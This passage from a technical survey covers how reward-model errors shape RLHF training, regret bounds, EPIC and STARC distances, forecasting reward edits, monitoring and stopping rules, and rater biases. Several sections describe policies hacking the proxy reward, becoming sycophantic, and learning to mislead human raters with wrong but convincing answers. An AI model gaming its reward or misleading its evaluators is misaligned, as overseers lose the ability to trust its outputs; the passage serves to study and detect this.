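Accuracy also counts every misranked pair as equally bad. Shang and colleagues analyzed how different errors affect a policy during training, in a simplified setting with one prompt and exact gradients. In their main example, the best answer has a true reward of 1, a mediocre answer has 0.8, and all the others have −1.

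Suppose that the policy starts by writing the best answer 1% of the time, the mediocre one 20% of the time, and many different bad ones the rest of the time. Its average reward is then −0.62. If each answer's features are unrelated to the others', the push on an answer is

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big),$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's average score. The table gives the push at the start of training, first with the true rewards and then with a reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1.

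| Answer | Probability | Push with true rewards | Push with the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1% | +0.016 | +0.020 |
| Mediocre | 20% | +0.284 | −0.004 |
| All others | 79% | −0.300 | −0.016 |

With the true rewards, the update toward the mediocre answer is more than 17 times as strong as the update toward the best one, because the policy writes the mediocre answer more often. The mediocre answer soon crowds out the best one. Once the policy writes it nearly all the time, the average reward is close to 0.8. Training then stalls, because the best answer is only 0.2 above average and the policy almost never samples it. With the error, training reinforces only the best answer. Shang and colleagues prove that the error can shorten training by an arbitrarily long time if the best answer is rare enough at the start.

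They sort errors into harmful, benign and beneficial ones by their effect on how fast the gold reward rises:

| Error | Usual effect |
|---|---|
| A bad answer gets the highest score | Harmful: the policy learns to write it |
| A bad but common answer gets a middling score | Harmful: training stalls around it |
| An answer gets a wrong score that is still below the policy's average | Benign: the answer loses probability anyway |
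| An answer that the policy almost never writes gets a wrong score | Benign: it hardly affects training |
| A mediocre but common answer gets a low score | Beneficial: the policy moves on to better answers |

These effects depend on the policy, the length of training, and the answers' features. A low score for the mediocre answer helps only if the policy can find the best one. If it never does, the low score just trains the policy away from an answer worth 0.8. When the best and mediocre answers have similar features, making one more likely can also make the other more likely, so the mediocre answer need not slow progress toward the best one.

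The claim about rare answers needs the most care. In the proof, an answer's score is harmless if the answer is rare enough, but that probability threshold shrinks exponentially as training gets longer, so an error that is harmless in a short run may not be in a long one. The proof also assumes rewards between −1 and 1, whereas Kwa and colleagues' examples, in which a policy exploits extremely rare answers, need errors far larger than that range allows. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion with a different argument, proving that errors among the highest-scoring answers largely determine how a faulty reward affects training.

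Shang and colleagues found some evidence of stalling in real language models. They added two constraints to each prompt, such as starting the response with a verb, and trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO. One reward gave half a point for each constraint the response met, and the other gave a full point only for meeting both. When the model already met one constraint much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward taught it both. When the constraints started out about equally hard, both rewards tended to work. There were exceptions, including cases where partial credit taught both constraints and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

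### Harm-aware accuracy

Harm-aware accuracy is Shang and colleagues' attempt to turn this into a test. It forgives an error if all the rejected answers score below $\bar r(x)$, the average score of the policy's own answers to the prompt. With $y^+$ for the chosen answer and $y^-_k$ for the rejected ones, an item counts as correct if

$$\max_k r(x,y^-_k) < \max\big\{r(x,y^+),\ \bar r(x)\big\}.$$

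Suppose the reward model's scores for the policy's answers to a prompt average 2.0, and it gives the chosen answer 1.2 and the rejected one 1.5. This is an error under ordinary accuracy but not under harm-aware accuracy, because training would make the below-average rejected answer less likely anyway. If the rejected answer scored 2.5, both measures would count an error.

This measure can overrate a reward model. In the example, the chosen answer also scores below the policy's average, so training will make that answer less likely too, even if it is excellent. A reward model that scored every test answer below the policy's average would get 100% on this measure, however it ranked them. This could happen if the test answers came from models much weaker than the policy, so they need to be about as good as the policy's own answers.

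In Shang and colleagues' experiment with 13 reward models, harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but still weakly. Picking the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy also usually captured more of the available gain than picking by ordinary accuracy. Giving more weight to test answers that the policy was likely to write did not consistently help, so errors on improbable answers don't seem to be the main reason that accuracy predicts so poorly. The choice of prompts and answers mattered more, since accuracy on RewardBench 2 was much less predictive than accuracy on examples from the training prompts.

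Harm-aware accuracy takes little more work to measure than ordinary accuracy. A tester has to sample some answers from the policy and score them, which takes little compute compared with a training run. On this evidence, it is slightly better than ordinary accuracy at screening out bad reward models, but still a poor way to choose among decent ones.

### A low average error does not prevent a large loss

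A tester could measure the errors in a reward model's scores instead of checking its rankings. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) proves that demanding conditions must hold before a very small average error ensures that a policy trained on the scores loses little true reward.

The argument is short for a single choice among a finite number of answers. Let $D(y)$ be the probability of answer $y$ in the test data, $d$ the smallest of these probabilities, and $\epsilon$ the average absolute error of the scores on the test data. A rare answer can have a large error without raising the average much, but its error can't exceed $\epsilon/D(y)$. If the policy always writes the answer with the highest score, its regret is at most

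$$\frac{\epsilon}{d}.$$

With 100 equally common answers and an average error of 0.001, the regret is at most 0.1, which is a useful guarantee. With a million answers, the limit rises to 1,000, which is uninformative if all rewards lie between −1 and 1, because the regret then cannot exceed 2 anyway. An ordinary prompt has far more than a million possible answers.

A reward model can have a low average error on the starting policy's answers and still lead to a bad policy. Suppose that 99.9% of those answers have a true reward of 0 and a score of 0. The other 0.1% are all the same bad answer, with a true reward of −1 and a score of 1. The average error on test data drawn from the starting policy is only 0.002, but a policy that maximises the score will always write the bad answer.

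Fluri and colleagues prove that, for decisions with several steps, a low enough average error guarantees low regret when the test data cover every possible step. How low the error has to be depends on the coverage. They also prove that for any fixed error above zero, there are realistic data distributions on which a reward model can achieve that error and still produce a policy with high regret. A penalty for moving away from the starting policy doesn't remove the problem.

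In the example, training with a KL weight of 1 raises the bad answer's share from 0.1% to only 0.3%, but a weight of 0.2 lets it reach 13%, and a weight of 0.1 lets it reach 96%. A strong enough penalty prevents the failure, but it would limit the rise of a rare, excellent answer just as much.

A developer can get a guarantee by penalizing a different measure of distance. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses the chi-squared divergence,

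$$\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^{2}\right]-1,$$

which grows very fast when a rare answer becomes common. Raising the bad answer from 0.1% to 96% gives a KL divergence of about 6 but a chi-squared divergence of over 900. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between proxy and true reward on the starting policy's answers. If both gains are in units of the starting policy's standard deviations, then for a single choice

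$$\text{true gain} \ \ge\ \frac{1}{\rho}\Big(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}\Big).$$

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives the matching penalty weight as $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times the standard deviation of the proxy reward.

The guarantee is cautious, as best-of-N sampling shows. Under the normal noise model, a reward model with 75% accuracy has a correlation of 0.71 with quality. At N = 4 the expected gain under that noise model is 0.73 standard deviations, but the guaranteed gain is only 0.32. The guaranteed gain falls to 0.21 at N = 8, and no gain is guaranteed by N = 16. The guarantee is this low because it covers the worst possible arrangement of errors, including one in which they all fall on the top-scoring answers. It is useful in practice because $\rho$ depends only on the starting policy's answers, so a developer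 can estimate it from human ratings before training begins. *Correlated Proxies* tested the chi-squared penalty in several environments where policies are known to exploit the reward, and it often led to a higher true reward than the KL penalty.

### EPIC

Researchers have also tried to measure the distance between two reward functions in a way that bounds regret. This work comes from general reinforcement learning, where an agent moves through a series of states and collects a reward at each step.

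Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced the EPIC distance, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first removes differences that can't affect which policy is best. For a reward model that scores whole answers, the equivalent step would be to subtract each prompt's average score. It then takes the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of situations, called the coverage distribution, and converts it to a distance:

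$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

The distance is 0 when the adjusted rewards agree up to scale, 0.71 when they are unrelated and 1 when they are opposites. Computing it doesn't require training a policy, so a poor result can't be caused by the training algorithm. It can also detect faults that don't affect behavior in the training environment. If an agent should prefer A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks C above B, the agent still goes to A, and the error affects its behavior only when A becomes unavailable.

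Gleave and colleagues prove that a policy optimal for the learned reward has regret of at most a constant times the EPIC distance. The constant includes a factor $K$, which is large if either reward's optimal policy often visits situations that are rare in the coverage distribution. The same coverage problem makes average error unreliable.

A maze experiment illustrates this. One learned reward came from regression on true reward values and another from preference comparisons. A third reward, called Mirage, was deliberately misleading: it matched the true reward everywhere except near one spot far from the goal, where it gave a higher reward than at the goal. The table shows each reward's EPIC distance from the true reward under three coverage distributions, and the true return of a policy trained on it (higher is better).

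| Reward | Random policy | Expert policy | Mixture of both | Return after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Preference comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Mirage looks better than either learned reward when judged on the situations that a random or an expert policy reaches, but it trains by far the worst policy. Only the mixture policy exposes the flaw, because it often gets around the wall and then wanders. The experiment's designers knew where the trap was, but someone testing a reward model for a language model would have to find test answers that resemble the ones the policy will discover later.

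### STARC

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, criticize EPIC's guarantee for scaling regret by the size of the reward function. That size can be large even when the best and worst policies earn nearly the same reward, so even the worst policy can have low scaled regret. EPIC can also assign a positive distance to two reward functions that rank all policies identically.

They propose instead a family of distances called STARC (standardised reward comparison). A STARC distance removes every difference that can't change the ranking of policies in the environment, rescales both rewards to the same size, and measures how far apart they are. It is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way. For a given environment, there are constants $L$ and $U$ such that the worst-case regret, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, lies between $L$ times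 and $U$ times the distance. Worst-case regret is therefore low if and only if the distance is small. Any other distance with such upper and lower bounds can differ from STARC only by constant factors. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, a STARC distance had a correlation of 0.86 with regret, compared with 0.78 for EPIC.

The constants can be very large. Suppose there are a million possible answers, half with a true reward of 1 and half with −1, and the proxy differs only in giving one bad answer 1.1. After centering and rescaling, the two rewards are only 0.002 apart, but a policy that maximises the proxy always writes that bad answer and earns a true reward of −1 instead of 1. The guarantee still holds, but $U$ must be at least about 480, which is too large for the guarantee to be of practical help. Estimates of the distance are also noisy. For a simulated robot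 arm, the team estimated a distance of 0.90 between two rewards whose true distance was zero, although the estimates put five reward functions in the expected order.

Neither distance detects when the gaps between a reward model's scores are small. Under both, the distance between the scores (1, 0, −1) and (0.1, 0, −0.1) is zero. That is correct for a policy that maximises the reward without limit, but wrong for one that trains for a fixed time under a fixed KL penalty. Shang and colleagues make the similar criticism that an error can preserve the ranking of policies and still slow training, or change the ranking and do no harm.

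More fundamentally, both distances compare the learned reward with the true one, which nobody has for human preferences. Early stopping has the same problem. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a rule for stopping training before the true reward falls, but it requires an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. If the real angle is larger than that limit, the rule may in the worst case protect no better than ordinary training.

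Gleave and colleagues suggest fitting a reference reward to a large set of human data and comparing cheaper reward models with it. Because EPIC obeys the triangle inequality, a reward model's distance from the true reward is at most its distance from the reference plus the reference's distance from the true reward. This bound is useful only if the last distance is known, and human data can establish it only for the kinds of answers that people have judged. Gleave and colleagues also suggest comparing reward models trained with different methods or data and trusting the largest group that agrees, which works only if the models in that group don't share a mistake.

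## Forecasting the effect of training and measuring again during it

Developers who edit or replace a reward model usually learn the effect of the change only after a training run. They can estimate part of the effect beforehand by sampling answers from the current policy and scoring them with both the old and the new reward model. The estimate gets worse as training moves the policy away from those answers, so they also have to measure again during the run.

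### Which way will the policy move?

Let $f(y)$ be anything a tester can count in an answer, such as its number of headers. A simple model of one training step multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{\eta r(y)}$, where $\eta$ is a small step size, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The average of $f$ after the step is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[f e^{\eta r}]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\eta r}]} \approx \frac{\mathbb{E}[f]+\eta\,\mathbb{E}[fr]}{1+\eta\,\mathbb{E}[r]} \approx \mathbb{E}[f]+\eta\,\operatorname{Cov}(f,r).$$

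Write $\Delta r$ for the new reward model's score minus the old one's. Subtracting the old reward model's effect from the new one's leaves the effect of the edit:

$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[f] \approx \eta\,\operatorname{Cov}(f,\Delta r).$$

The tester calculates the covariance separately for each prompt and then averages the results, because training compares answers only with other answers to the same prompt.

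Suppose that four equally likely answers have 0, 2, 4 and 10 headers, and that the edit changes their scores by −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.4. The averages are 4 headers and 0.1 points. The products of each answer's two deviations from these averages are 0.8, 0.2, 0 and 1.8. Their average, the covariance, is 0.7, which is positive, so headers should increase. With $\eta = 0.1$, the rule predicts 0.07 more headers per answer, and reweighting the four answers exactly gives the same figure. With $\eta = 10$, it predicts an average of 11 headers, more than any of the answers has, while the exact result is 9.5. The rule is reliable only for small movements.

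Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this rule on language models in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*. They point out that the same covariance appears if training continues until it reaches the best policy under the KL penalty. The multiplier is then $1/\beta$, where $\beta$ is the penalty weight, instead of the step size times the number of steps. The forecast has the same sign in both cases, but its size depends on how far training gets.

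### 54 runs with forecasts fixed in advance

The team started with six Qwen3 policies with 1.7 billion parameters, which had already trained for 600 steps against the same reward model. They retrained that reward model in eight versions, changing how much four features add to the score: headers and bold text, list markers, closing summaries, and lists of outside resources. A ninth version, the placebo, went through the same retraining with labels designed to leave its scores unchanged. The team then trained each policy against each version for 200 steps, for a total of 54 runs. Before the runs, they sampled 16 answers to each of 200 prompts from every policy, scored them with all nine versions, and fixed the forecasts and the analysis plan.

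They compared the covariance forecast with a more obvious one, made by deleting a feature from an answer, recording how much the score drops, and using those drops to predict how training will change the features.

Two of the eight edits made many answers hit the length limit, so the team left them out of the main analysis under a rule set beforehand. The other six edits and four features made 24 edit-feature pairs. For 20 of these pairs, the covariance forecast gave the same direction for all six policies, and all 20 were right. It explained 82% of the change in headers, list markers and length, compared with 50% for the deletion method.

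The deletion method also predicted all 20 directions correctly, and it predicted the size of the change in headers better than the covariance did. It did worse overall because it explained only 7% of the change in length, compared with 84% for the covariance. A reward model retrained to favor headers may also start to favor the long answers that contain them. Comparing old and new scores on whole answers reveals this shift, which deleting the headers misses.

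The 82% slightly overstates the forecasts' accuracy, because the team fitted one multiplier per feature to the results. The forecasts had fixed the directions and relative sizes of the changes, but not their absolute size. The multipliers came out between 41 and 49, far below the 200 that $1/\beta$ would give, so a developer can't simply calculate them from $\beta$. A stricter test applied the same multipliers to three real upgrades, in which a reward model trained on more data replaced the original. The forecast got all seven clear directions right and explained 66% of the change. The forecasting method also worked with GRPO, where the tester first divides each score by the standard deviation of the scores for that prompt.

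### Forecasting the gap between proxy and gold reward

The same rule can forecast quality if $f$ is a quality score. The team used the average of two Skywork-Reward-V2 models as the gold reward, put the proxy and gold rewards on a common scale in standard deviations, and used the gap between them as $f$. The table shows the forecast and the observed change in the gap. Both are relative to the placebo for the artificial edits and to the original reward model for the upgrades. The forecast has no multiplier, so only its sign and ranking matter.

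| Change to the reward model | Forecast | Steps 20–30 | Steps 160–200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headers up, lists down, summaries up | 0.009 | 0.023 | 0.070 |
| Headers up, lists down, summaries down | 0.008 | 0.024 | 0.100 |
| All four features up | 0.005 | −0.001 | 0.004 |
| Headers and lists up, summaries down | 0.001 | −0.006 | 0.160 |
| Headers, lists and summaries down | 0.000 | −0.008 | 0.106 |
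| Headers down, lists up, summaries down | −0.009 | −0.029 | 0.232 |
| Upgrade to a Llama model, 20,000 pairs | −0.033 | −0.066 | −0.136 |
| Upgrade to a Qwen model, 80,000 pairs | −0.065 | −0.103 | −0.380 |

The forecast's ranking of the six artificial edits had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the measured results over steps 20 to 30, but −0.77 over steps 160 to 200. The edit with the most promising forecast narrowed the gap at first but had widened it the most by the end. A 30-step pilot run would have misled a developer just as badly, because the early results put the edits in nearly the same order as the forecast.

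With only six edits, a correlation of −0.77 could be due to chance. But the ranking reversed again in a second batch of runs and in a third that used GRPO. All three batches used the same six edits, so it is still unclear how often the ranking would reverse with other edits.

The real upgrades kept their order through step 200. Wang and colleagues connect this to headers, because the policy moved furthest from its starting point when an edit made headers less valuable, and none of the upgrades did that. A simpler explanation may be that later drift would have had to be much larger to change the order, since the forecasts for the upgrades were several times larger than those for the artificial edits.

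In a separate experiment, the team lowered the value of headers and lists together and recalculated the covariance at step 400. It had doubled under a strong KL penalty and changed sign under a weaker one. A forecast made at the start can therefore be wrong about the direction later in the same run, and the remedy is to sample and score again at a checkpoint.

A narrower gap doesn't necessarily mean better answers, because the gap also narrows when the proxy reward falls. The team applied the rule to 13 earlier changes to the training reward, such as length penalties. It ranked their effects on the gap at step 100 with a correlation of 0.97, but their effects on gold reward with a correlation of only 0.40. The team already knew the outcomes of these changes when they designed the test.

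Sampling also misses rare behavior. An answer that the policy writes once in 10,000 tries has a 73% chance of never appearing among 3,200 samples, but it can still turn up during training and become common.

### Predicting a whole policy from existing ones

*PoEM* predicts a complete policy that a developer can sample from and read. The method needs several policies that developers have already trained from one starting model, each on a different reward. If the new reward is a weighted sum of the old ones, with weights $\alpha_k$, then the best policy under the KL penalty is

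$$\log \pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) + \sum_k \alpha_k \log\frac{\pi_k(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \text{constant}.$$

Suppose the starting model gives a token a probability of 0.10, a policy trained for accuracy gives it 0.20 and a policy trained for brevity gives it 0.05. With weights of 1 for accuracy and 0.5 for brevity, the predicted probability is $0.10\times 2\times 0.5^{0.5}\approx 0.14$ before rescaling. The method repeats this calculation for every token, which only approximates applying the formula to whole answers.

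To find the weights, the method scores a small set of answers with the new reward and fits those scores to the log ratios by regression. It then checks the fit on answers it has held back. If $\tilde r$ is an answer's score minus the average for its prompt, and $\hat r$ is the regression's prediction, the coverage score is

$$1-\frac{\sum(\tilde r-\hat r)^2}{\sum \tilde r^{\,2}}.$$

It is 1 if the existing policies fully account for the new reward, and 0 if the regression does no better than predicting each prompt's average.

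The predictions were accurate when the new reward was a combination of old ones. For three mixtures of correctness and length in mathematics, predicted accuracy was within 1.3 percentage points of the trained policy's, and predicted average length was within 15 tokens. A harder test combined policies trained on the five smaller reward models in the Skywork-Reward-V2 family to predict the result of training on the 8-billion-parameter Llama version. The prediction matched the trained policy's gain in reward and was closer to that policy than a second training run with a different random seed was.

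For rewards that are not combinations of old ones, coverage helps identify which predictions to trust. The researchers counted a prediction as a failure if it recovered less than half of the gain and was no closer to the trained policy than the starting model was. Of 23 predictions with high coverage, 3 failed, compared with 15 of 27 with low coverage. The cutoff between high and low coverage was usually 0.3, but in one group of ten reward models every score fell below it, so the researchers split that group at its median. In another group, coverage was near zero but the predictions still recovered more than half of the gain. A developer therefore has to find a suitable cutoff for each set of policies.

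The language models in these tests had at most 1.7 billion parameters. The researchers also didn't test whether the method predicts unintended effects, which is what a developer would most want from a preview. A new reward could teach the model an exploit that appears in none of the scored answers, and coverage would still look high.

### Which answers to grade during training

Once training starts, a tester should regularly sample new answers from the current policy and grade them with both the training reward and a better standard. Using the same held-out prompts each time makes the checks comparable. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026), the audit study that the forecasting work builds on, ran these checks every 10 steps with 500 prompts. It also gave gold scores to 10% of the training answers but did not use them in the reward.

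This can be expensive. Their policy wrote 5,120 training answers every 10 steps, so grading 500 more adds only about a tenth to the number of answers graded. But the better judge in *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cost 20 times as much per token as the training judge. At that ratio, grading those 500 answers would cost about twice as much as scoring all the training answers. A tester with less money can check less often, though a check every few hundred steps could miss the peak.

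The audit study measured how much of the gain in proxy reward had no matching gain in gold reward:

$$1-\frac{\Delta\,\text{gold}}{\Delta\,\text{proxy}}.$$

The unbacked share is the fraction of the rise in proxy reward that comes without a matching rise in gold reward. If the proxy reward rises by 2 standard deviations and the gold reward by 1.2, the unbacked share is 40%. The measured share after 600 training steps was between 41% and 66%, depending on the policy and reward model. In one run, it was 7% at step 50 and 39% at step 600. The gold reward in that run peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat, so nearly all the later gain in proxy reward was unbacked.

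Average scores hid some large changes in behavior. The researchers asked the trained policies ordinary factual questions and questions about studies, laws and towns that don't exist. Policies trained with a Llama-based reward model left 67% or 98% of the ordinary questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21% before training. Policies trained with a Qwen-based reward model invented details about the nonexistent things 97% to 100% of the time, though they already did so 83% to 95% of the time before training. The 500 monitoring prompts came from a dataset that rarely includes such questions. A tester should therefore add a few hundred prompts aimed at specific failures and report those results separately.

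### By what independent standard?

The standard has to be better than the training reward, and its errors should differ from the reward's as far as possible. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used three strong judge models from different developers to check answers to 300 prompts every 25 steps. Each check measured the share of rubric criteria newly marked as met by the training judge that all three judges rejected. Counting only newly met criteria separates what training is teaching now from errors that were there at the start. With a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, the share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With a much stronger one, it stayed between 15% and 21%. These figures are probably too low because they exclude criteria that only one or two of the three judges rejected.

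The three judges used the same rubric as the training judge, so they couldn't detect anything the rubric left out. Judges using the rubric preferred the model trained with the stronger judge to the original model, but judges comparing answers without a rubric preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise. At least one check should therefore not use the rubric.

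A standard also stops being independent once it influences training. In one part of the audit study, the researchers replaced the proxy reward with the gold reward on a random sample of training answers and subtracted a penalty for large unbacked scores. With 2% of answers audited and heavy penalties, the unbacked share fell from 41% to 20%. But judges that had played no part in training preferred the final policy's answers to the starting policy's 67.2% of the time, compared with 66.6% without audits. The penalties directly lowered the unbacked share, so someone tracking only that measure would have thought the audits were a success. Auditing 20% of answers with lighter penalties raised the judges' preference rate to 71.4%.

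Choosing which answers to audit by a fixed rule has a different weakness. When Wang and colleagues audited answers on which two reward models disagreed by more than a set amount, slightly more answers than expected fell just below the cutoff. The excess was 3.7%, but its difference from a run with random audits was not quite statistically significant. The policy's drift also raised the share of answers audited from the planned 5% to 8.2%. Targeted audits can find more errors, but only a random sample gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate, so testers who use targeted audits should also audit some answers at random.

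### Checking calibration as the policy changes

Some reward models give the probability that an answer is correct. Such a model is calibrated if about 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are right. The usual measure sorts answers into groups $b$ by score and averages the difference between each group's accuracy and its mean score:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{mean score}_b\big|.$$

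Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, measured this while training a small Qwen3 policy on mathematics problems for 100 steps. They recorded whether each of the policy's 25,600 answers was correct, but did not use that record in the reward. Their reward model, calibrated on other models' answers and then frozen, had an error of 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a judge that used the same underlying model but whose scores came from its ordinary next-token probabilities. The reward model's average score stayed 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy throughout training, so there was no sign that the policy was learning to inflate the score.

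This evidence is encouraging but limited. The researchers were testing their own company's model, with one run per reward. Each run lasted only 100 steps, whereas the gold score in the medical run in *Rubric Dropout* didn't start to fall until about step 240. The better-calibrated reward also didn't clearly train a better policy. Its policy scored 76.8% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.5% for the policy trained with the other judge, and chance could explain the difference.

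Calibration also failed when the problems changed. In a separate run on problems that the policy mostly got wrong, the reward model's average predicted probability of a correct answer was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest recalibrating on about 100 labeled answers from the new problems. They hadn't tried this on hard mathematics, but 100 labels cut the error on programming answers from 0.142 to 0.090. Recalibrating hardly changes which answer ranks higher, so it can't fix a reward model that ranks wrong answers above correct ones.

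### When to stop

The clearest reason to stop training is overoptimization. In the medical run, the share of criteria that the better judge marked as met rose to 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's figure kept rising to 72%. Yang and colleagues advise testers to watch for the two curves to diverge and to ignore the size of the gap, because one judge may be stricter than the other. A constant difference in strictness can't make one curve fall while the other rises. The better judge's errors could still change as the policy changes, which is a reason to have people read some of the answers.

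The training reward can't give this warning by itself. In all four of the main runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, it was highest at or near the final checkpoint, even when the judges' scores had peaked long before. They found a signal in the policy's probabilities that takes less computation than a full check. The policy writes answers with the rubric in view, and the tester measures how much less probable those answers are when the rubric is hidden. With the weak training judge, this difference stopped shrinking partway through training. In all four runs, its best value came within 100 steps of the peak in the judges' scores. Four runs are too few to justify stopping training on this signal alone, but a tester could use it to decide when to run a full check.

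*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes stopping training after two consecutive declines in an outside evaluation and keeping the best checkpoint. On simulated training curves, where healthy runs kept improving, the rule caught 99% of the runs that were getting worse, and 98% of the runs it stopped were getting worse. Real gold scores, however, often level off, and then noise alone can trigger the rule. If quality is flat and the errors are independent, three checks in a row have a one in six chance of coming out in descending order, and ten checks have a 77% chance of including such a sequence.

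A tester can avoid most false alarms by requiring the fall in gold score to exceed the margin of error. If the difference between two checkpoints' gold scores on the same prompt has a standard deviation of 1, the margin on the average difference over 500 prompts is $1.96/\sqrt{500}$, or about 0.09. The highest of many noisy checks also tends to overstate quality. In the audit study's simulations of training runs in which quality never fell, comparing the end of training with the highest single check showed an average apparent fall of 0.09. Smoothing the curve first reduced this to 0.02.

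A flat gold score is also a reason to stop if the proxy reward is still rising, since more training then raises the reward without improving measured quality. The developer should stop a run if invented facts or unanswered questions rise sharply, whatever the average scores are. If only the calibration has drifted, the developer can pause, label some of the current model's answers and recalibrate before continuing.

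## When raters approve of wrong answers

Checks during training can detect a fall in quality only if the graders notice it. If graders approve of certain wrong answers, the scores they give will rise along with the proxy reward as the policy learns to write more of those answers.

Random disagreement between raters averages out over enough votes, but an error that most raters share does not. Suppose that on some kind of question each rater has only a 40% chance of picking the right answer, because the wrong one sounds more confident. A majority of three raters picks the right answer 35% of the time, a majority of 11 picks it 25% of the time, and the majority of a large enough group would almost never pick it.

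A reward model trained on such labels learns the error. If 60% of raters prefer the wrong answer, then with unlimited data the Bradley–Terry loss puts the right answer $\log(0.6/0.4)\approx 0.41$ points below it. Suppose a tenth of the test pairs are like this and the majority is right about the rest. A reward model can then agree with the majority on every pair, for a measured accuracy of 100%, and still prefer the wrong answer on a tenth of them. More labels or a better fit wouldn't reveal the problem, because both bring the reward model closer to the majority's preferences, including the wrong ones.

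### Raters who favor agreement

One well-documented error is favoring answers that agree with the user. Researchers call a model sycophantic if it endorses what the user believes even when the belief is false or unwise. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people rated sycophantic answers 0.38 points higher in quality than other answers and were more inclined to use the model again. After reading the sycophantic answers, they were also surer that they were in the right and less willing to repair a conflict. A label based only on perceived quality would mark the sycophantic answer as better. The rater's own state while labeling can also cause errors, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes an audit for these.

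Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how a preference for agreement reaches the policy. Take a prompt that states a false belief, and let $P(y_1\succ y_0)$ be the share of raters who prefer an agreeing answer $y_1$ to a correcting answer $y_0$. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters exactly, agreeing answers score higher than correcting ones by an average of

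$$B=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(y_1\succ y_0)}{1-P(y_1\succ y_0)}\right],$$

taken over pairs of the starting policy's answers. By the covariance rule used for forecasting, light training makes the policy agree more often when $B$ is positive. Heavy training can have the opposite effect if a few answers have extreme scores.

The overall vote share does not determine the sign of $B$. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the agreeing answer in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% do in the tenth, because the agreeing answer there endorses an absurd claim. Raters choose the agreeing answer 54% of the time overall, but $B$ is about −0.09, so light training would make the policy agree slightly less.

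To see how often real reward models favor agreement, the team took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a correct one. For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 answers that went along with the user's error and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. As N grew, the answers selected by best-of-N became more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the rest.

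These results don't show that raters caused the preference, since a reward model that can't identify the right answer could also favor the wrong one. But that can't fully explain the preference, because Fein and colleagues found a similar bias on questions that each reward model had answered correctly before the user's suggestion was added.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, because that person may hold the false belief. They haven't tested this. If they are right, votes on Chatbot Arena and ratings from a chatbot's own users are especially risky labels for questions that contain a mistake.

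### The misleading-humans experiment

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training makes a policy's mistakes harder for people to catch. They used two tasks with known answers. In the first, the policy read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's unit tests (34 on average).

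The team trained small Llama 2 and DeepSeek policies with PPO. For the reading task, they tried a general reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes and a task-specific one trained on people's judgments of such arguments. For programming, they rewarded passing the two easiest unit tests, because a pilot study had shown that raters checked programs with about two simple tests of their own.

The raters were 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience. The readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage, while the students had ten minutes and could run the code. Raters judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing whether an answer came from before or after training. In the table of results, false acceptance is the share of wrong answers that raters approved, measured on questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training.

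| Training reward | Change in approval (points) | Raters' error rate | False acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

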